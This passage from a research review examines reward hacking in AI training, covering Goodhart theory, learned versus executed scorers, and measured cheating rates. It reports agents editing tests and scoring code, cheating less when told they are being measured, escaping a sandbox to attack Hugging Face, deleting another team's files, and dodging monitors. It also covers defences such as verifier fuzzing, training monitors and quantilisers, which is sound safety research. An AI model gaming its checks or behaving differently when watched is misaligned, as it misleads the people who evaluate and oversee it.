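They attribute most of the decline to the extremal kind. A reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, which is true up to a point. Optimisation then produces answers much longer than any in the training data, past the point where extra length helps. Wang and colleagues note that superficial signs of quality dominate the score on such unfamiliar outputs.

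Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could. That warning matters more now that coding agents sometimes edit their own tests.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically how a reward can fail even when it isn't applied to anything unfamiliar. As in the proofs about hackable rewards, they plot each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to the direction in which its return increases fastest. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true return increases too. But eventually the policy reaches a side of the shape and can only move along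 it, which may reduce the true return.

A simplified coding agent shows this in two dimensions. It can repair more of a bug, up to 1, and add more special cases for the tests, up to 3. The proxy reward is twice the repair plus the special cases. The true reward is twice the repair minus the special cases, because special cases make the code worse.

| Stage | Repair | Special cases | Proxy | True reward |
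|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair complete | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Highest proxy | 1 | 3 | 5 | −1 |

At first the agent both repairs the bug and adds special cases, in the proportion that raises the proxy fastest, and the code improves. Once the bug is fully repaired, the agent can raise the proxy only by adding special cases, and no available change raises both rewards. This happens even though the rewards haven't changed and the angle between them stays at 53 degrees.

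Hitting a limit also slows the proxy's growth, which provides a warning. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a designer can avoid any decline by stopping as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved}} \;<\; \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert$$

where θ is the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward, and the last term is the proxy's steepest possible rate of increase. In the example that rate is √5, or about 2.24, and the sine of 53 degrees is 0.8, so the threshold is 1.79. The agent gains 2.24 per unit of distance until the repair is complete and only 1 afterwards. The rule stops it at exactly the right point. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20 degrees would get a threshold of 0.76 and let the agent continue to the worst outcome.

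The experiments covered 30,400 combinations of small environments and rewards. True return rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The decline was less severe for agents that looked only a short way ahead. The stopping rule prevented every decline, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because it has to stop when return might start to fall under any true reward within the angle, even if return under the actual one would have kept rising.

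The calculation is also impractical for a language model, which has far too many situations to list. But a designer who can get expert judgements on some of the agent's behaviour can estimate the angle, and it is at least sensible to collect those judgements when the proxy's growth slows.

### Errors with heavy tails

Many developers try to limit over-optimisation by penalising KL divergence from the starting policy. How well this can work depends on how large the proxy's rare errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy as true quality plus an error. The error has a light tail if large errors become rarer at least exponentially fast as they grow, and a heavy tail if they become rarer more slowly, so that an occasional error is very large.

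To raise its average proxy score by about 10 points or more through occasional answers with errors above some size t, a policy needs to give such answers about 10/t of the time. The table compares the divergence when errors above t originally had a probability of 1/t³ (a heavy tail) and e⁻ᵗ (a light tail).

| Size of error, t | How often the policy uses it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
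|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

Under a light tail, the policy needs a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the starting policy, whichever errors it uses. Under a heavy tail, it can get the same increase with almost no divergence by using larger errors less often. Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed error, some policy earns an arbitrarily high proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. True quality hardly changes, because the policy behaves almost exactly as before. A KL penalty cannot rule out such a policy, although training may not find it.

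If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, true quality rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty, provided that quality has no upper limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also traces the outcome to the tail of the error, and distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

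Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. The larger, with 7 billion parameters, gave 16,000 texts written by a chat model scores that looked close to a bell curve, which has light tails. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. If a policy had produced the best string they found 1% of the time, its KL divergence would have risen by over 13 nats and its average score by less than 0.03. These reward models didn't appear to have the catastrophic weakness, but two models are a small sample, and a stronger search might find larger errors.

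If reward models have light tails, the declines that Gao and colleagues observed must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality, and they give an example to show how little dependence is needed. In the example, quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact except for answers with quality between −1 and 1, where it has random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

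Answers that score above 2 on this proxy have an average quality of about 0.57, but those that score above 4 average only about 0.32. Nearly all of the answers above 4 are middling ones that the proxy overrates by chance, because large errors on middling answers are much more common than excellent answers. Selecting for higher scores therefore gives a worse result here, even though the proxy is right on average for every kind of answer.

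A reward with an upper limit, such as 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, avoids the heavy-tail problem. Capping other rewards can distort them. For example, if a trading agent's reward stopped changing once a gain or loss reached a certain size, the agent would have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a loss of that size.

### Learned scores and executed programs

In all these explanations, the reward fails because the score differs from what it stands for. A scorer without that gap should therefore keep making better selections as the number of candidates grows. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, tested this by comparing a learned scorer with one that runs the program.

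In one small experiment, each of 60 tasks had a hidden program made of four arithmetic instructions, chosen from six such as "add 1" and "square". A candidate program's true reward was the share of eight inputs for which it gave the same output as the hidden program. The execution scorer ran each candidate and measured that share. The learned scorer scored candidates without running them, using a simple regression on program length and how often each instruction and pair of instructions appeared. The researchers fitted this regression to 1,000 labelled programs per task.

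A single random candidate had an average true reward of 0.079. Choosing the best of 2,048 candidates by executing them raised this to 0.831. When the learned scorer chose instead, the true reward rose until about 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104 at 2,048, although the scores the scorer gave its choices kept rising.

The contrast is real, but the experiment's design partly produced it. The researchers defined success as the same quantity that execution measured, so execution could not have failed as a scorer. They also made the learned scorer deliberately shallow. The experiment therefore compares a perfect scorer with a poor one, and does not show how a good learned scorer or a test suite that misses some bugs would perform.

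Reddy M and Karmakar answered part of this themselves in a larger replication, with ten instructions, about 10 billion possible programs and criteria fixed in advance. The collapse didn't recur. The true reward of the shallow scorer's choices levelled off, at 0.191 with 256 candidates and 0.184 with 4,096, a difference that could be chance. The choices of a stronger learned scorer kept improving throughout, from 0.056 to 0.357.

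Both learned scorers still missed a growing share of the available improvement as the number of candidates rose. At 4,096 candidates, selecting with the shallow scorer achieved 32% of the improvement achieved by selecting with execution, and the stronger scorer achieved 59%. If the shallow scorer's errors had been pure noise, its correlation of about 0.5 with true reward should have given about half of the improvement. The shortfall suggests that its errors followed a pattern and that selection favoured candidates that fit it.

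Language models acting as judges showed a milder version of the same problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote at least 32 solutions to each of 60 Python problems, and a judge picked one from a group of 2 to 32 without running any. When Haiku itself was the judge, the chosen solution earned 84% of the best available score with 2 candidates and 73% with 32. When the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, the figure fell from 86% to 82%, a drop small enough to be chance.

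The researchers also looked for solutions that a judge overrated, and found severe cases on 13% of the problems where solutions differed in quality. They hadn't asked the model to deceive the judge. When they did ask, the "subtly wrong" code it wrote was mostly correct. Ordinary variation produced more misleading answers than this attempt at deception, although finding the worst cases required the test results, which a judge wouldn't have.

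Best-of-n only selects from what a policy already produces, so the most relevant test for training is an experiment with GRPO. The experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems for 400 steps, using four sources of reward, and measured performance by running the real tests on every answer.

| Source of the reward | Final reward in training | Final score on real tests | Best earlier score on real tests |
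|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scorer, never updated | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Learned scorer, updated with an AI judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Learned scorer, updated with test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Real tests | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

When the scorer was left unchanged, performance rose and then fell. By the end, the model was writing fragments of about 17 tokens that the scorer rated highly but that almost never worked. Running the tests on just 10% of recent answers and refitting the scorer to the results every 25 steps prevented most of the decline.

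But the model that trained on real tests didn't keep improving either, and ended a third below its own best score. Some stretches of training may have contained easier problems, which would explain why all four runs had peaks of similar height, but it is hard to tell with only one run of each kind. The model trained on real tests clearly finished ahead, but its score didn't rise steadily as in the small experiment.

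### Whether reality can be gamed

Reddy M and Karmakar draw a much larger conclusion from the advantage of execution, writing that "reality is the unique reward function that cannot be gamed, only predicted". They propose training AI systems to make predictions and scoring those predictions against what happens.

A fluent explanation can persuade a judge that a broken program works, but it cannot make the program return the correct output. To make a reward, though, somebody has to choose what to observe, build an instrument to observe it and turn the result into a number. An agent can exploit each of these steps without faking any outcome. In CoastRunners, the boat did hit the targets. Code that returns memorised answers does pass the tests those answers came from. In the experiment that let a small model overwrite its evaluator, the altered program did run and report success.

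The experiments couldn't have revealed such problems in the small program-writing tasks, where the only goal was to match the eight outputs. The GRPO runs used real tests as the final standard, so an incorrect program that passed them would also have counted as correct.

Later in the same paper, the researchers accept much of this objection. They list ways an agent could attack the process: escaping the isolated environment in which its code runs, manipulating what the instruments measure, delaying the check, or making only easy predictions. They add that a system rewarded for accurate predictions might make the world more predictable in ways nobody wants. They propose keeping the part that everyone has to trust small enough to audit, and rechecking a random share of results. None of the misleading programs they found had attacked the testing software, but they don't expect this to hold for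 more capable models.

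## How often current models exploit their rewards, and what reduces it

More capable models attack their testing software, and several organisations now measure how often. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates new AI models, tested its programming tasks on people and AI agents to make the tasks hard to cheat on. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) nevertheless describes models that changed tests or scoring code, or obtained an existing solution. According to Rogero, who cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a programming test called MirrorCode.

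Cheating on this scale makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated the cheating attempts. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text, but the finding is unflattering to OpenAI, so their approval is no reason to doubt it.

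### What each rate counts

METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly defines cheating in its cybersecurity tests as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the institute tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

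The US standards agency NIST instead defines cheating by what the evaluator intended. If a model finds the published answer to a test question online, NIST counts that as cheating even if nobody had forbidden it. NIST's definition is better for interpreting test scores, but a customer who wants to know whether a model follows instructions would learn more from the institute's.

The same results can also yield different cheating rates, depending on which attempts are counted and what they are divided by. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. Passes obtained by cheating were therefore about 15% of all attempts and 37% of all passes. Kouremetis also reports an overall propensity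 to cheat of 33%, which presumably includes attempts that cheated and still failed.

Some benchmarks are designed to make cheating easier to identify. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in ordinary programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. ImpossibleBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, alters the tests so that they contradict the instructions, which means an agent can pass only by cheating. NIST reports that some leading models cheated on a majority of these tasks.

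*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models on multi-step tasks in which an agent might skip a required check, infer the answer from information left accessible, or tamper with the evaluation. At least one of the models never took such a shortcut. Rogero adds that, in Thaman's results, models that behave well on the standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions.

### Whether more capable models cheat more

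Benchmark results differ on whether more capable models cheat more. On ImpossibleBench, they generally did, although Rogero notes that Claude models were an exception. The software company Cursor found the same pattern in coding agents, except among GPT models. On SpecBench, which tests agents on long programming projects, more capable models cheated less.

Differences in task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose that models cheat only when they can't find an honest solution. In a made-up example, a weaker model cheats on 10% of the tasks it can't solve honestly, and a stronger model cheats on 30% of the tasks it can't solve honestly, because it finds more loopholes.

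| Tasks | Weaker model solves honestly | Weaker model cheats | Stronger model solves honestly | Stronger model cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard | 20% | 8% | 80% | 6% |
| Impossible | 0% | 10% | 0% | 30% |

The stronger model cheats slightly less on the moderately hard tasks, because it can usually solve them without cheating, but three times as much on the impossible ones. Thaman's result with harder tasks fits this explanation. The exceptions for Claude and GPT models don't, and they suggest that a developer's training matters at least as much as capability.

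The newest figures also suggest that training affects how often models exploit their rewards. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker's site with others reported by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

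| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. For example, Faisal mentions an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted something another team was using. The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the models near the top is unreliable, but the gap between 4% and 50% is far too large to be due to chance.

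### What the low rates leave open

Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5 on the same test, so at least one developer has found ways to prevent many of the shortcuts that evaluators look for. It is less clear whether its agents would behave as well outside tests.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes running Claude Fable 5.2 in environments that contain a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in about 10% of attempts overall, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, peralice added a line to the prompt explaining that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

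This could mean that Fable 5.2 cheats less when it believes somebody is measuring its behaviour, in which case tests would understate how often it cheats in ordinary work. The model might also have taken the line as a hint that the shortcut was unwelcome. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. In some of the model's apparently honest solutions, the numbers in the code also differed from the ones it reported.

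Graders miss some cheating as well. Meta's HackBench consists of 169 records of AI agents doing research, each with at least one cheating command that human auditors have located. A record contains 264 commands on average, and typically only one is a cheat. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that the best AI detector, Claude Opus 5, got an F1 score of about 65 out of 100 for finding the right commands, and that all but one of the others scored below 53. People had inserted 128 of the cheats, and these may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

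Most of these rates also come from agents working alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated on their own did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had visibly rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Developers who catch a cheat should therefore probably delete it from the shared record as well as reject it.

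The share of runs in which a model cheats also doesn't measure how serious the cheating is, because a skipped check counts the same as an attack on a company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

### Telling the model not to cheat

The cheapest remedy is to ask. METR tried this in 2025 by adding different sentences to the prompt for a task.

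| Added to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to keep to the methods the designer had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| The same request, but with the term "reward hack" | 70% |
| An explanation that the work would help Alzheimer's research, so shortcuts would do harm | 70% |

None of these made much difference. The percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests small samples, so even the apparent increase to 95% may be due to chance.

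Threatening a model with a penalty seems to reduce cheating more than asking it not to cheat. The AI safety training organisation BlueDot published a reproduction of METR's result with OpenAI's o3 model. Telling o3 that it had to train its own model instead of copying the reference one changed nothing, but warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification substantially reduced the cheating. Kouremetis similarly found that the propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% with a prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure.

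A threat of disqualification changes what the grader is likely to reward, whereas a request only states what the user would like. A model that mainly seeks the grader's reward would respond to the threat and ignore the request, so these results are consistent with the evidence of reward-seeking in o3. They don't prove this explanation, because the studies used different models and tasks.

Even under the harshest prompt, eight of Kouremetis's 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the prompts increased cheating in four models. The models also switched from searching the web for answers to probing the test infrastructure. Efroni's benchmark is partly designed to test whether a prompt can prevent exploits that its writer did not think of. Permission to cheat during training, discussed earlier, limits the wider misconduct that cheating can cause, but the model still cheats.

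### Finding a verifier's bugs before training

A developer can also remove the loopholes. Software engineers often look for faults by "fuzzing", or feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this to verifiers. Ray generates answers known to be right or wrong and runs each through the verifier under test and a stricter one. Any answer that the tested verifier accepts but the stricter one rejects may reveal a loophole.

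Ray tried the method on three verifiers with deliberate bugs, then fixed the bugs one at a time.

| Verifier for | Wrong answers accepted at first | Especially useful fix | Accepted after all fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 of 120 | Require a clearly marked final answer (100 → 28) | 0 |
| Requests to software tools | 437 of 500 | Check the values in the request (374 → 187) | 0 |
| Short programs | 55 of 100 | Ignore printed text and check what the program returns (55 → 26) | 0 |

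The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because Ray planted the bugs and wrote the strict versions to catch them. A test of an existing open-source mathematics checker is more informative. The checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, and in all 10 the correct number appeared somewhere in the text but not as a properly stated final answer.

Another checker accepted all 40 correct answers and none of the 60 wrong ones. But it could not parse 24 of the 100, compared with 10 for the first checker, so it might reject correct answers in formats that the test didn't include. A third program, which checks the format of tool requests, accepted none of 80 wrong requests only because it could not parse any of them. A fuzzing test should therefore include plenty of correct answers, because a verifier that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

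Ray also ran simple search programs against the verifiers. When rewarded by the faulty arithmetic verifier, one program reached an average reward of 0.97, but only 15% of its answers satisfied the strict verifier. When rewarded by the strict verifier instead, the same program reached 0.76. The experiment used no language model, so it shows that an optimiser can find such bugs easily but not how soon a real policy would.

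### Watching how the agent got its result

Fuzzing examines only the answer, so it can't show whether a correct answer came from an illegitimate source. For example, a coding agent that finds and uses the published fix for a bug will pass any test of the code. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team addresses this by recording what the agent does as it works.

The team first made its environments harder to exploit, for example by deleting later changes from each project's history, and then reviewed the agent's behaviour. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% of all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the tests or the evaluation software passed only 41% to 47% of the time. The team concludes that its precautions had kept tampering from helping the agent pass. That may be right, but an agent probably tampers most often when it is stuck,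 and those attempts would have had a low pass rate anyway.

To counter retrieved solutions, the team added a monitor to training. It compares each attempt's commands, file edits and network use with a list of suspicious patterns, and a match lowers the reward. An AI reviewer periodically checks recent attempts for new kinds of shortcut, and the team adds the recurring ones to the list. The table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench, the set of real bug reports. The third row is the sum of the first two.

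| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed but triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Triggered the monitor, whether or not they passed | 37.76% | 1.31% |

Monitoring lowered the total pass rate by almost 8 points, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the model that cheated.

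The paper's introduction credits these gains to the monitor together with the filter for badly specified tasks, but the comparison in the table tests only the monitor. In a separate experiment, the filter improved results on two of the three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

A bigger weakness is that the monitor used in training was also used to count clean passes. If the agent learned a shortcut that the monitor doesn't detect, passes that used it were counted as clean. But about a third of the monitored model's clean passes would have to be undetected cheats to cancel the whole gain, even if the other model had none. That seems unlikely, but an independent audit of a few hundred passes would settle it.

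### Several judges at once

When no test can check the work, a developer may have to rely on reward models or AI judges. Training several and combining their scores should help if they make different mistakes. The combined score can be the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

Adding judges, like repeating one judge's verdicts, does little about shared errors. Suppose each of three judges overrates 5% of bad answers. If their mistakes were independent, all three would overrate the same answer in only 0.0125% of cases. But if a shared preference for long answers leads all three to overrate the same 4% of bad answers, the two extra judges help little.

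Coste and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' set-up with groups of reward models and found that using the lowest score in the group, or penalising disagreement between the models, greatly reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups helped more when their models differed from the start of pretraining and not just in fine-tuning. But the groups did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the models in a group sometimes made the same error.

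The Qwen Team's work on web pages contains a small example of AI judges sharing errors. Two judges each ranked eight models by the quality of the pages they made, which amounts to 28 pairwise comparisons. The reported correlations imply that the judges disagreed with each other on one pair, while the first disagreed with human raters on four pairs and the second on three. The first judge must therefore have made all three of the second's mistakes. The team presents the agreement between the judges as a sign of reliability, but both are Qwen models and agree with each other more than with people.

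### Limiting the optimisation

Another approach is to keep the flawed reward but limit how far the policy can exploit it. Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, proposed in 2016, is the simplest version. It starts from a policy that people trust, such as one that imitates human workers. It ranks that policy's possible outputs by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random instead of taking the best.

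With q = 1%, a quantiliser makes no output more than 100 times as likely as it is under the trusted policy. If the trusted policy does something disastrous once in 10,000 attempts, the quantiliser does so at most once in 100, however high its proxy score. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, since it makes no output more than n times as likely.

A limit on KL divergence is much weaker. The quantiliser in this example has a divergence of log(100), or 4.6 nats, but another policy with the same divergence could raise the probability of disaster from one in 10,000 to about 57%.

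The quantiliser's guarantee limits how much it can improve on the trusted policy, because good outputs can't become more than 100 times as likely either. If the trusted policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, the quantiliser solves it at most once in 10,000. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the agent applies the rule to each decision separately. Over ten decisions, the factor of 100 could become 100¹⁰, so the rule has to apply to whole plans. The starting policy also has to be trustworthy. If a model already cheats in half of its attempts and the proxy favours cheating, the top 1% may consist entirely of cheating attempts.

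Most developers use a KL penalty because it fits easily into training. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The policy changed less, but its true quality was no better for a given amount of change.

Laidlaw and colleagues, who also proposed the narrower definition of a hackable proxy described earlier, recommend penalising a different quantity, called χ² (chi-squared) divergence. If π₀ is the starting policy and π the new one, it is

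$$\chi^2 = \sum_x \frac{\pi(x)^2}{\pi_0(x)} - 1$$

This grows very fast when the policy does something that used to be extremely rare.

| Change in behaviour | KL divergence (nats) | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A common action goes from 10% to 20% | 0.044 | 0.11 |
| A rare action goes from one in a million to 1% | 0.082 | 100 |

The KL penalty is only about twice as large for the second change as for the first, but the χ² penalty is about 900 times as large. A χ² penalty therefore prevents the exploit that Kwa and colleagues described, in which a policy earns a huge average reward by occasionally using an enormous error.

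The penalty comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and measure each reward's gain in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If the correlation is 0.8 and χ² is 1, the true reward is certain to rise when the proxy rises by more than 0.6 standard deviations. If the proxy rises by 0.9, the true reward rises by at least 0.375. With a correlation of 0.3 and the same χ², the threshold is 0.95, so the true reward may not rise when the proxy rises by 0.9.

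The method therefore helps when the proxy is already a good measure of how well the agent ordinarily behaves and training can raise it without changing that behaviour much. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the change over all the situations the agent encounters and the actions it takes, because a few altered actions in a long task can lead to entirely new situations. In their experiments, which included a language model trained on human preferences, this worked better than a KL penalty. As with the quantiliser, the guarantee offers little assurance about a model that starts out cheating, since the cheating would already lower the correlation.

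### Whether verifiers must keep changing

The Qwen Team claims that no fixed reward can remain effective as a policy becomes more capable, and that developers must therefore keep improving their verifiers throughout training.

There is good evidence that this is often necessary. The team's unmonitored model kept a high pass rate late in training while its clean pass rate fell sharply. Rogero describes agents that look for another way to cheat when developers close the first, including Qwen agents that tried to get around a block on certain network actions. Reddy M and Karmakar's learned scorer also worked much better when they kept updating it.

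The Qwen Team compared a monitor that it kept updating with no monitor. It didn't test a monitor that stayed the same, so the results can't show how much of the benefit came from the updates.

The general claim also has clear exceptions. The Lean kernel did not have to change as AlphaProof got better at proving theorems. Zhang's small models trained on incomplete tests without learning to exploit them. A fixed verifier seems to be enough if its errors are too few or too scattered for a policy to learn to exploit, and some verifiers for mathematics and programming may already meet that standard.

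Continual improvement also takes a lot of work. Someone has to read the agent's attempts, decide which ones are cheating and check that each new rule doesn't punish honest work. Scores from before and after a change are no longer comparable. An AI reviewer could do the reading, but HackBench suggests that it would miss many cheats. Each update also trains the policy against the latest detector, which may favour cheating that the detector misses. Rogero notes that training models directly against monitors of their written reasoning can have this effect.

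One way to reduce the cost is to use feedback that people produce as they work. The Qwen Team collected about 536,000 reactions from its company's software engineers to a coding assistant's work. It trained on these reactions directly instead of building a fixed reward model from them, because it expected a stronger policy to exploit such a model. This raised the score on one private benchmark by 13.3 points. However, about 77% of the reactions were neutral and only 3.5% were positive, and engineers can react only to faults they notice.

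A developer can save effort by matching a verifier's upkeep to the task. If an exact check exists, the developer can fuzz it thoroughly once and then audit it only occasionally. Continual updating is worth the effort when success depends on judgement or the agent can reach outside information, but it works only while the people and programs looking for new exploits can still detect them.
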